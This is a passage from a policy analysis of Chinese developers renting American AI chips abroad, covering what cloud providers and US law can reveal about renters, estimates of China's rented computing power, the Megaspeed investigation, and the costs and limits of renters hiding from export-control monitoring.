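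After all this, the provider still knows who the customer is, how many chips it rents and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much data goes in and out. A provider determined to see more might attack the hardware, as security researchers with physical access to a machine have sometimes done successfully. But such an attack is very different from routine monitoring, and a customer that discovered it would leave.

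Confidential computing could also help an inspector if the renter cooperated, because a signed statement can prove that a certain program ran without revealing the data. The statement is useful only if someone has examined the program to establish what it does, and a Chinese developer has little reason to show its code to an American examiner. The renters the US government would most like to monitor also have the strongest reason to pay for confidential computing.

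### A large run is not the same as a dangerous model

A provider might establish from the bill and the power readings that a Shanghai company trained a model using about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP between March and June. It would not know whether the company was building a chatbot for a bank or a tool for finding weaknesses in other countries' software, and a single general-purpose model may be able to do both.

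The size of a training run is also an unreliable guide to the model's abilities. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is about 4 per cent of the 69 million chip-hours needed to reach Heim and Egan's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under their scheme, a foreign company could have rented enough computing power to train V3 without reaching even the first warning level.

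The same uncertainty applies on a smaller scale to INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that rents chips in Indonesia. It has access to about 2,300 Blackwells for what it describes as financial and scientific work. Tan considers this enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. Whether that is right seems to depend on what counts as leading, because by DeepSeek's figures, 2,300 Blackwells are considerably more powerful than the cluster that trained V3.

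Somebody has to test a model to learn what it can do. Anyone can test a model that the renter releases to the public, so the billing records add little except how much it cost to make. The records may be the only warning of a model that the renter keeps private, but they reveal little about its capabilities. They are probably most useful for helping an intelligence agency decide where to look.

### What Microsoft's records showed

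Microsoft's inquiry into the Israeli intelligence unit that kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud is a rare public test of what a provider can learn from its business records. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 25 September 2025 that the company had used its own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not looked at the customer's content.

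Those records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s story by showing that Israel's defence ministry had used AI services and Microsoft's storage in the Netherlands. This was enough for Microsoft to act. But a storage bill doesn't show whether the files contain phone calls or satellite photographs. The *Guardian* learned what the unit was storing, and what it did with the recordings, from leaked documents and interviews with people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

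Microsoft had the billing records all along. After an earlier review, it said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. That review was not necessarily careless, because whether the technology was used for surveillance is a somewhat different question. But the records became evidence of surveillance only after journalists told the company what to look for. SWIFT's records were similarly most useful to investigators who already had a suspect.

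In one respect, the case makes business records look more useful than they are. The Israeli military was a large, well-known customer that worked closely with Microsoft's staff, so the company had years of emails to search as well as invoices. A developer that rents chips through a sales office in Singapore would leave far fewer records.

### How the information can reach Washington

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what a cloud provider can volunteer. A company that offers storage or computing to the public may not disclose a customer's files unless the customer consents or another exception applies, such as a life-threatening emergency. It also may not volunteer records about a customer to the US government, with similar exceptions. A US appeals court held in 2011 that the law protects foreigners too, at least when their data is in the United States. Providers could probably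 share regional totals of the kind Heim and Egan proposed more freely, because those totals would not identify customers.

The government can instead demand information from the provider. It can get a customer's name, address and means of payment with a subpoena, but it generally needs a warrant from a judge to get the contents of files. These powers are meant for investigating crimes, and for years it was legal for a Chinese company to rent American chips. The licensing rule of November 2026 gives investigators more grounds to use these powers, because a large unlicensed rental at an overseas data centre may now be a violation.

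Intelligence agencies have a broader power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that it lets them surveil non-Americans outside the United States and compel American companies to help. A special court approves the programme each year but does not have to approve each target, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 702 covers companies that store or process data for the public, so it can apply to a provider of rented compute. Agencies could therefore target an engineer in Shanghai who uses chips in Virginia, but generally not a Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in the United States, which the law treats as American.

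Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress postponed the deadline twice, by 10 days and then by 45, according to The Washington Times (2026). A further extension failed in the House on 11 June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law lapsed at the end of the next day. Congress had still not renewed it by 18 July, according to ModernAction's *Congress has not renewed a major surveillance law after Section 702 lapsed* (2026).

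The surveillance has continued since the law lapsed. The court approved new year-long certifications on 17 March, and these remain valid until March 2027 even without the law, according to the Brennan Center, a New York institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* confirms that companies that have received orders under the programme must still hand over material. It is less clear whether the government could now serve a first order on a company that had none in June. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a law firm's note for providers, says the government has previously tried to renew existing orders before the law expired. A young AI cloud company might contest its first order.

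The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. That indicates how valuable the programme is in general, but not whether agencies use it on companies that rent AI chips. Tan says only that agencies "might" gain visibility into Chinese developers this way, and calls the value of the intelligence an open question. If agencies did collect a renter's emails, they could learn about its plans and purposes, which a power meter cannot measure. Confidential computing would protect the renter's model but not those emails.

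Some members of Congress want cloud providers to do more to report misuse. On 26 June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), it addresses adversaries who rent restricted chips through American cloud companies instead of buying them. The act would give providers the tools to "flag suspicious behavior and report misuse", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). A clear legal channel for such reports would be a real change, given the limits on what providers can volunteer now. But if a provider sees only a customer's name and charges, it will have little to flag except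 the size of those charges.

### At home, abroad and at foreign companies

Under American law, the location of the chips matters less than the nationality of the company that runs them. In 2018, after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. It requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls when it receives a valid demand, wherever the data is stored.

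| Who runs the chips | What Washington can demand | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| An American company, in the United States | Records and files, by subpoena, court order or warrant; help with surveillance of renters abroad under section 702 | The need for legal grounds, and any encryption to which the company has no key |
| An American company, in a third country | Much the same, because the company still controls the data | The same limits, and privacy or secrecy laws in the host country |
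| A foreign company with no business in the United States | Nothing directly | The host government, which may refuse to help or want something in return |

The US government still has some ways to get information about the third kind of provider. As Tan notes, BIS can attach conditions to chip exports, so it could require a foreign buyer to keep records of its customers. A friendly host government might share what it knows. American agencies can also tap cables or break into computers abroad without a court order for each foreign target. This may give them access to a data centre whose owner would not cooperate, but the data they collect is likely to be incomplete, and they may learn little from well-encrypted traffic.

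### Do Chinese companies rent abroad to avoid being watched?

Tan suggests that Chinese companies "most likely" choose third countries to avoid American surveillance, but gives no evidence for this. It is hard to think of a public document that would settle the matter.

The law supports only part of the suggestion. A Chinese company that moves its work from an American provider's data centre in Virginia to one the same provider runs in Malaysia gains some protection, since Malaysian law may limit American access and American agents cannot simply search the site. But the provider must still answer American demands for data it controls, and the company's engineers in Shanghai are as open to surveillance as before. To avoid most of this exposure, the company would have to use a non-American provider.

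Some Chinese companies have rented from non-American providers, including Tencent through its Japanese contract. But American cloud companies are also building data centres in South-East Asia. If many Chinese customers there sign with Amazon or Microsoft, fear of surveillance cannot be their main reason for avoiding data centres in the United States.

Chinese companies may have other reasons to rent in South-East Asia rather than the United States. Data centres there are closer to China and to many of the companies' foreign users, which matters for inference but hardly for training. Prices may be lower and waiting times shorter. A Chinese company may also worry more about being cut off in the United States, or about the publicity, than about being watched there. The pattern itself is uncertain, because Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States too and that much less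 information about it is public.

A fairer test would compare the prices of American and non-American providers in the same country. If Chinese companies in Malaysia regularly paid more to rent equivalent chips from a non-American provider, location would not explain the difference. Likely reasons would include privacy from Washington and protection from a sudden cutoff. The prices needed for this comparison are in the providers' contracts.

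## What the renter gains from rented computing power

Capability transfer is the difference between what a renter can do with rented compute and what it could have done with the Chinese-made, legally bought and smuggled chips it could get. If a developer rents 10,000 chips but would otherwise have found 6,000 equivalent chips on the black market, the rental gave it the use of only 4,000 more. If it would have found none, the rental may have made the whole project possible.

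The alternatives to renting are poor. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Smuggled Nvidia chips are as fast as rented ones, but Nvidia will not service them, so a large cluster may be hard to keep running. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 models in 2024 on American hardware.

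### What the renter keeps

A renter keeps the weights of its finished models, which it can run on other chips, adapt or publish. The weights lose value as competitors improve, but nobody can take them back.

Experimental results may be worth more. A developer that tests forty designs at small scale and finds one that works can train it at home without repeating the thirty-nine failures. The findings would fit in a short document. The developer's engineers also learn how to keep thousands of chips working together, though some of that skill applies only to Nvidia's machines. If the developer sells a service that runs on the rented chips, it keeps the revenue.

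A developer that loses access to rented chips has to delay its next training run until it finds others, and customers of any service running on the rented chips may leave before then. The developer also has fewer chips to fix any flaw it later discovers in its model.

### The reported rentals

The sizes of most rentals are unknown. Tom's Hardware reports that INF Tech's chips in Jakarta fill 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system. At 72 chips per rack, that is 2,304 chips. According to Tan, Tencent's $1.2 billion contract in Japan covers 15,000 B200s, which belong to the same Blackwell generation. In March 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion.

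A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If a renter uses 40 per cent of that capacity for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the totals are:

| Renter | Host country | Reported | Chips | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | November 2025 | 2,300 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent | Japan | December 2025 | 15,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | March 2026 | 36,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

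INF Tech's true figure is probably nearer 1.8 × 10²⁵, because the chips in GB200 racks run about a tenth faster than ordinary B200s.

Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Tan, but the amounts they used are not public. A data centre executive in Singapore, quoted by TechSpot, called renting there "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally. Tan adds that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

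### Was INF Tech's cluster too small?

Tan argues that INF Tech has orders of magnitude fewer chips than it would need to train a new leading model. The leading American developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, but their stocks of chips give some idea of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI put a tenth of them into one run for 90 days, again at 40 per cent of capacity, the run would total about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about thirty times what INF Tech could do in the same period, five times what Tencent could, and twice what ByteDance could in Malaysia.

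Tan's remark is roughly right when compared with the biggest American runs. A factor of thirty is about one and a half orders of magnitude, and it would reach a hundred if OpenAI used a third of its chips. OpenAI has presumably added many more chips since.

INF Tech's cluster has enough chips to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was among the world's best in early 2025. The cluster is equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, which could deliver V3's reported 2.8 million chip-hours in about 20 days. Some analysts suspect that DeepSeek understated the total, but even a run that took 50% more chip-hours would need only a month. These estimates cover just the final training run, not the experiments that came before it, and a start-up may lack engineers as skilled as DeepSeek's.

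The November rule sets a low threshold for a licence, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million TPP. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200's is about 36,000. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) used the same conversion to equate 790 million TPP, a limit in an earlier American rule, with roughly 50,000 H100s.

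INF Tech's cluster is seven or eight times the threshold. A renter that stayed just below the threshold could still match V3's chip-hours in about five months.

### How much of China's computing power is rented?

The most detailed public count comes from the newsletter ChinaTalk. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source of chips it could identify, in H100-equivalents:

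| Source | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, Chinese companies rented a little over a third of their computing power. The first line, the million, is the weakest figure because the three rentals with known sizes make up only about an eighth of it. ChinaTalk estimated the rest from ranges for other projects, the largest being a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

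A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from the work Chinese AI companies do and also arrived at 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the article's total depends on a guess. It estimated that the work requires about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divided by 20 per cent, its guess for the share of China's chips in use at any moment. A guess of 30 per cent would have given 1.9 million, and 10 per cent would have given 5.6 million.

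In a newer estimate from October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that China rents about 24 per cent of its AI computing power abroad and gets another 22 per cent from smuggled chips. The Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026) and ServerNews' Russian report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) both describe the study. The institute estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with about a million of them rented. The two studies therefore agree on the amount rented and differ mainly on how much other computing power China has.

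About a quarter is probably the best available figure for late 2026, but it is imprecise. King thinks the lower end of her range, 670,000, is the most likely if press reports are accurate. The US government may not have known much more. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was still mapping the rentals in August 2026. The agency began this work after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew attention to the rentals.

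The gain from renting depends partly on the number of smuggled chips, which are the closest substitute for rented ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, 50% more than ChinaTalk's count. A later, higher figure comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That would be 1.0 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's figures for the power each chip needs, depending on the mix of old and new chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, Chinese developers have more smuggled chips to fall back on than the earlier counts imply, and renting adds proportionally less to their computing power.

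### Running models, and the chips left at home

Renters also use the chips to serve customers. ByteDance wanted its Malaysian cluster partly to meet demand from users around the world, according to Reuters. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies need about 431,000 H100-equivalents to run models and 128,000 to train them. The million or so they rent is about eight times what they need for training, so either they use many rented chips for other work or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

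A developer that rents chips to run one model can free its own chips to train another. Suppose it has 20,000 chips in China and needs 12,000 of them to answer users, half of whom are abroad. It rents 6,000 similar chips in Malaysia for the foreign users. It can then use 14,000 chips at home for training, up from 8,000, a gain of 75 per cent. The provider in Malaysia sees only an ordinary chatbot service, while the extra training takes place in a building where no American company has records. Heim and Egan's half-yearly totals might have revealed that the company had sent work abroad, but not what it did with the chips it freed.

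A developer can train a model on rented Blackwells and run it on H20s at home, which makes better use of the hardware than the reverse. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s before April 2025. The H20 is a poor chip for training because it has only about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed. But it moves data in and out of memory quickly, which matters most when a model is answering requests, and ChinaTalk suggests it may be better than an H100 for that work. A count in H100-equivalents leaves out the gain from using the two kinds of chip together.

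Rented chips seem useful for large training runs despite the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. The chips need fast links to each other, but the engineers can wait a fraction of a second for a response, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained large models this way. ChinaTalk doubts that the million rented chips it describes are much use for such runs, because of the delay. A reader commenting on its article suggested a more plausible obstacle, China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad.

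SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may respond to the November rule by training at home and running their models overseas. Training, the most demanding work, would then run on their weakest chips. Their models could still reach foreign users even if Chinese companies rented no chips, because many of the best are open-weight, meaning that anybody can download them. AI Frontiers notes that Western companies run them on American chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services helps these models spread. A developer may earn little from a model it gives away, but it gains users and a reputation, which it would keep even if it could no longer rent chips.

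### Rented Blackwells or purchased H200s

A buyer can keep using a chip after the seller changes its mind, and can combine several purchases into one cluster. A Chinese developer that bought all 75,000 H200s allowed under the reported licence cap could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice Tencent's total in Japan, every 90 days until the chips wore out or became obsolete.

But a renter can get a better chip than a buyer can. The January rule in the Federal Register eased sales only of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which excludes every Blackwell mentioned here. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as an H200. If an H200 lasts four years, a B200 does the same work in about 21 months. Renting a B200 for longer than that gives the developer more computing power than buying an H200 would.

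Tencent's contract comes to $80,000 per chip, which would pay for about three years at $3 an hour. In that time, Tencent would get considerably more computation from each chip than from an H200 over its whole life. The five- to seven-year contracts that Tan describes would widen the gap, unless the US government cut them short. The advantage of renting over selling therefore depends on whether and how early the government would interrupt a contract.

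Renters can also move to newer chips sooner. In early 2026 Chinese companies were negotiating to use systems built on Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, in South-East Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that had bought H200s would have chips two generations older than Rubin.

The comparison assumes that renting and buying are substitutes. As of June 2026, Beijing had not let its AI companies take delivery of the H200s Washington had approved, so most renters had no real option to buy. Huawei's chips and smuggled ones are a better baseline for measuring what they gained by renting.

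### Why the gap between models does not measure the gain

The Institute for Progress put the best Chinese models about 6.5 months behind the best American ones in October 2026, ServerNews reports.

The gain from rented compute is the difference between how far behind Chinese developers are with it and how far behind they would be without it. The current gap alone doesn't show this, because other things also narrow it. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress considers distillation a key reason why China trails by only months even though the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for training. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously. Better training methods and smuggled chips also narrow the gap. In addition, American companies have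 stronger models that they have not released, so a comparison of public models understates their lead.

The Institute's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much time the rentals save China. Without new restrictions, the Institute expected China's computing power to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, and the rented part from 1.0 million to 2.8 million. At that rate of growth, losing 24 per cent of the total would set China's computing power back about five months. By the end of 2027, China would have 6.0 million without the rentals, a setback of about seven months. These estimates assume that nothing replaces the rentals, and they measure chips rather than models. The effect on training could be larger, because the rented chips are among the best China can use.

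The share of computing power that comes from abroad could be much larger for individual companies. 정 reports that Moonshot expects the loss of overseas computing power to lengthen the time between its main models from six months to a year or more, because Chinese chips could not fill the gap. If the pace of its releases is proportional to its computing power, Moonshot must get at least half of that power from abroad, about twice the national share. Moonshot may be exaggerating to win a bigger allocation of domestic chips, though a company hoping to keep its rentals has little reason to tell Washington how much it needs them.

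Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, was already having trouble with GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release in November, as overseas computing power became harder to get. The rule had been in force for only about a week, and data centres that already served Chinese companies had until February to obtain a licence. Any shortage at that point probably came from providers acting early or from new capacity that never arrived.

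## How renters can stay out of sight

Until November 2026, most Chinese companies had no legal reason to hide that they were renting American chips. The new licence requirement gives them one, and some will probably look for ways to rent without the US government noticing. Because they had so little to evade before, there is little direct evidence of how well they could do it. The closest evidence comes from chip smuggling and from banks' efforts to identify their customers.

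A renter can conceal its name, the amount it rents or its purpose, or it can go to a provider that nobody watches. Each undermines a different premise of the case for renting:

| What the renter does | What the US government could still learn | Premise at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rents through an intermediary or shell company | An accurate bill with the wrong name on it | The supplier can see what matters, and can cut off the right company |
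| Spreads its work over many accounts or providers | Several customers of modest size | Evasion is limited, so large training runs do not go unnoticed |
| Misdescribes its work | The right name and the full bill | The supplier can see what matters |
| Moves to an unwatched provider | Only what spies, journalists or the host government find out | The supplier controls a hub |

Customers linked to China have reportedly reached cloud providers through intermediaries in countries with permissive rules, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. An intermediary may be a shell company, which has little business of its own and exists to hold assets or sign contracts for somebody else. It may also be an ordinary reseller that buys computing power in bulk, in which case the provider may not know who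 uses its chips. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, directed the Commerce Department to make foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their customers.

The November rule gives some renters a reason to misdescribe their work, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show a user. Power readings might confirm that a customer's chips were training something, but that wouldn't rule out a recommender system, which also needs training.

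A renter can avoid monitoring without concealing anything by moving to an unwatched provider. Tang and Tran warn that if rules differ between countries, demand could shift to foreign providers or to American companies' data centres abroad. The US government would keep some power over the foreign providers as long as they needed American-designed chips, but it might not know who their customers were.

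### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a cloud company in Singapore that two governments have been investigating since at least early 2025. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), it began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023. It advertises itself as an Nvidia partner and offers H100s and Blackwell systems. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars. It spent less than $1 million of cash on investments in 2024, so it presumably got most of its equipment on credit or through a similar arrangement.

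*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this only as a suspicion. Providing such remote access would have been legal at the time. American investigators were instead looking into whether Megaspeed had sent the chips themselves to China.

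The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating whether several companies had made false declarations when buying servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere.

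For four months, Singapore did not know that the United States was also interested in Megaspeed. In May 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Singapore found out on 24 June, when BIS officials carried out a check at Megaspeed. The same day, Singapore's police interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, and took her passport because she did not live in Singapore.

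The police then needed records from other countries. They asked Supermicro, an American server supplier, for information and got limited cooperation. From July 2025 they repeatedly asked the US authorities for help, but had received little by November 2026. In February 2026 they concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began.

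The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, and that some American officials suspected her of spying for China. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November (Reuters, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, 2026). On 16 November the government issued the rule on remote access, and the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of describing an open criminal investigation. On 23 November the government moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026), and Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang.

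Much of what people have alleged about the case remains unproved:

| Allegation | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | Unproved. The US criminal investigation is open, and Megaspeed calls its business lawful |
| Companies made false declarations in Singapore | Unproved against Megaspeed. The police found too little evidence against Alice Huang |
| Alice Huang spied for Beijing | Unproved, and Beijing denies it. Reuters could not verify the reports, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage |
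| Jensen Huang broke the law | President Trump said the government had no evidence of this |

Even the Entity List decision does not settle whether any chips reached China. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). The listing names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Megaspeed said it was examining its own export practices (AFP, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Trump urged Nvidia to continue a similar inquiry (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026).

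If the main allegation is true, it counts against relying on foreign providers more than against renting itself. RAND proposed that companies like Amazon and Microsoft keep the chips. Megaspeed was a foreign customer of Nvidia, so the United States had already lost physical control of any chips Megaspeed bought.

The slow American response is a problem for both versions of the argument. Commerce suspected the provider in 2024 but did not list it until November 2026, after the scandal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had acted late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, Washington chose to leave a provider it suspected off the list for diplomatic reasons.

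### When one job becomes ten

A renter can stay below a monitoring threshold by dividing its work into smaller pieces. Several members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology noted that if a renter could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the threshold might have to fall tenfold to cover that job.

Heim and Egan's threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, which 48,000 H100s could reach in 60 days. If a renter divides that job equally among ten clusters, each uses 4,800 chips, performs 10²⁵ FLOP and costs about $35 million. Each cluster stays well below the first warning level, which is half the threshold. The government would have to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP to notice any of them.

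The number of extra customers this would affect depends on how many rent at each size. Suppose 20 customers exceed the higher threshold and 200 exceed the lower one, and ten of the 200 are really the same renter. None of the ten looks odd alone, so investigators have to compare customers with each other. The 200 customers form 19,900 pairs, 45 of which link two of the renter's accounts. A comparison that found every true match, but also wrongly matched 1 per cent of the other pairs, would produce 45 correct matches and about 199 false ones. The pattern of matches would help investigators somewhat, because the ten accounts would all match each other while the false matches would probably be scattered.

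Tang and Tran list information that such comparisons might need, including when customers log in, how they coordinate their jobs, and how they pay. A provider would have to collect it from every customer above the lower threshold, nearly all of whom would be innocent. They would want to know how long the provider keeps the data, who can see it, and whether anyone may use it for other purposes.

Other members of the working group thought that well-chosen thresholds would still affect few people, since ordinary research uses orders of magnitude less compute than a leading training run. They are probably right about the first tenfold cut in the threshold, because few university laboratories spend $35 million in two months. But a renter with a hundred clusters would force a second cut, to $3.5 million, and a third would lower it to $350,000, which many start-ups might spend.

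The threshold in the November rule, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is already much lower than Heim and Egan's. To stay below it, a renter that wanted 48,000 H100s would have to split them into at least 64 pieces.

### What identity checks have achieved in banking

Banks have had to verify their customers' identities for decades, but criminals have often used shell companies to get round the checks. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy these companies are to obtain. They emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted an untraceable one. International standards called for the firms to ask for proof of identity. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper documents, and about a fifth asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms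 in rich countries such as the United States. A cloud provider that accepts a company's registration papers is relying on a firm like these to have checked who is behind the company.

A provider would have learned little from Megaspeed's own papers. They name Swiftdata, another Singapore company, as its sole owner, and list two Singaporean citizens as the only officers of both companies. According to media reports, Alice Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023. Yet both governments describe her as chief executive in June 2025, and Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls her "one of the key controllers".

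Identity checks can also produce more warnings than the authorities can use. Europol found in 2017 that only about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports filed in the EU led to further investigation. Some cases begin without such a report. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records that another Singapore case, over suspected fraud by three men, started with an anonymous tip-off.

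A cloud provider has a large advantage over a bank because it has few customers to investigate closely. Spending $50,000 on checks for each of the 200 customers in the example would cost it $10 million. Those customers would pay it at least $7 billion, so the checks would cost at most about 0.14 per cent of that revenue. With $50,000 per customer, the provider could interview the company's managers, trace its money and ask who had recommended it, as well as read its registration papers.

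The provider might not want to know the answer, though, since it could lose a customer worth tens of millions of dollars. Fear of a penalty like the one BNP Paribas paid might change that. But the provider could then turn away honest companies in Malaysia, or companies anywhere just because their owners were Chinese, much as banks dropped some clients whose business was legal.

### Other ways to find hidden renters

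The suspended Affiliates Rule sets its ownership test at 50 per cent, which the Federal Register notice describes as consistent with long-standing Treasury practice. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but a restricted company can keep its stake in a business at 49 per cent, or control the business through its managers or debts. A test based on who controls a company would catch more of these arrangements, but it takes longer to apply and leaves honest companies less sure whether they will pass.

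**Sharing data between providers.** Heim and Egan propose that providers use encryption to compare lists of their large customers. This would expose a renter that used its own name with every provider, but not one that used a different company for each account, so providers must first establish who owns their customers. Competitors that exchange customer information may also break antitrust law. Heim and Egan suggest that sending usage data only from companies to the government could reduce that problem.

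An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, but this only shows that they were there that day. To learn who had used them, the inspector would need the provider's records, and other customters might object to having their records shared. The working group thought it "quite doable" to require data centres abroad to screen users and keep auditable records, because the US government can attach such conditions to chip exports. It thought restricting foreigners' use of chips inside the United States would be legally harder.

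**Location checks.** Nvidia has developed software that can report which country a chip is in, though it apparently works only on Blackwell chips and cannot switch them off. Early demonstrations of such methods were accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is too coarse to tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, but precise enough to tell Johor from mainland China, more than a thousand miles away. A working check could therefore have helped to settle whether Megaspeed's Blackwells had left for China, but probably not whether its H100s had. It would not detect a Shanghai developer renting a chip in Johor, because the chip would be where it should be. The working group saw the method as a way to decide which chips to investigate first. Location data is also much less intrusive than records of what customers do.

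### What it costs to hide

Small experiments and copies of a finished model are easy to spread over many providers because they do not have to communicate with each other. A single training run is much harder to divide. Chips in one data centre may exchange results every second, whereas sending two terabytes of weights between data centres over a 10-gigabit link would take about 27 minutes. Developers can make the exchanges less frequent, especially with newer training methods, but the clusters then learn separately for longer, which may produce a worse model.

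Hiding also costs money. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips for 90 days cost about $65 million. Suppose an intermediary adds 20 per cent and charges the full $78 million in advance, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody closes the account halfway through. The renter pays $13 million more and loses another $3.9 million of prepaid time on average, which makes the run about a quarter more expensive. A developer with no legal way to get the chips might well accept that.

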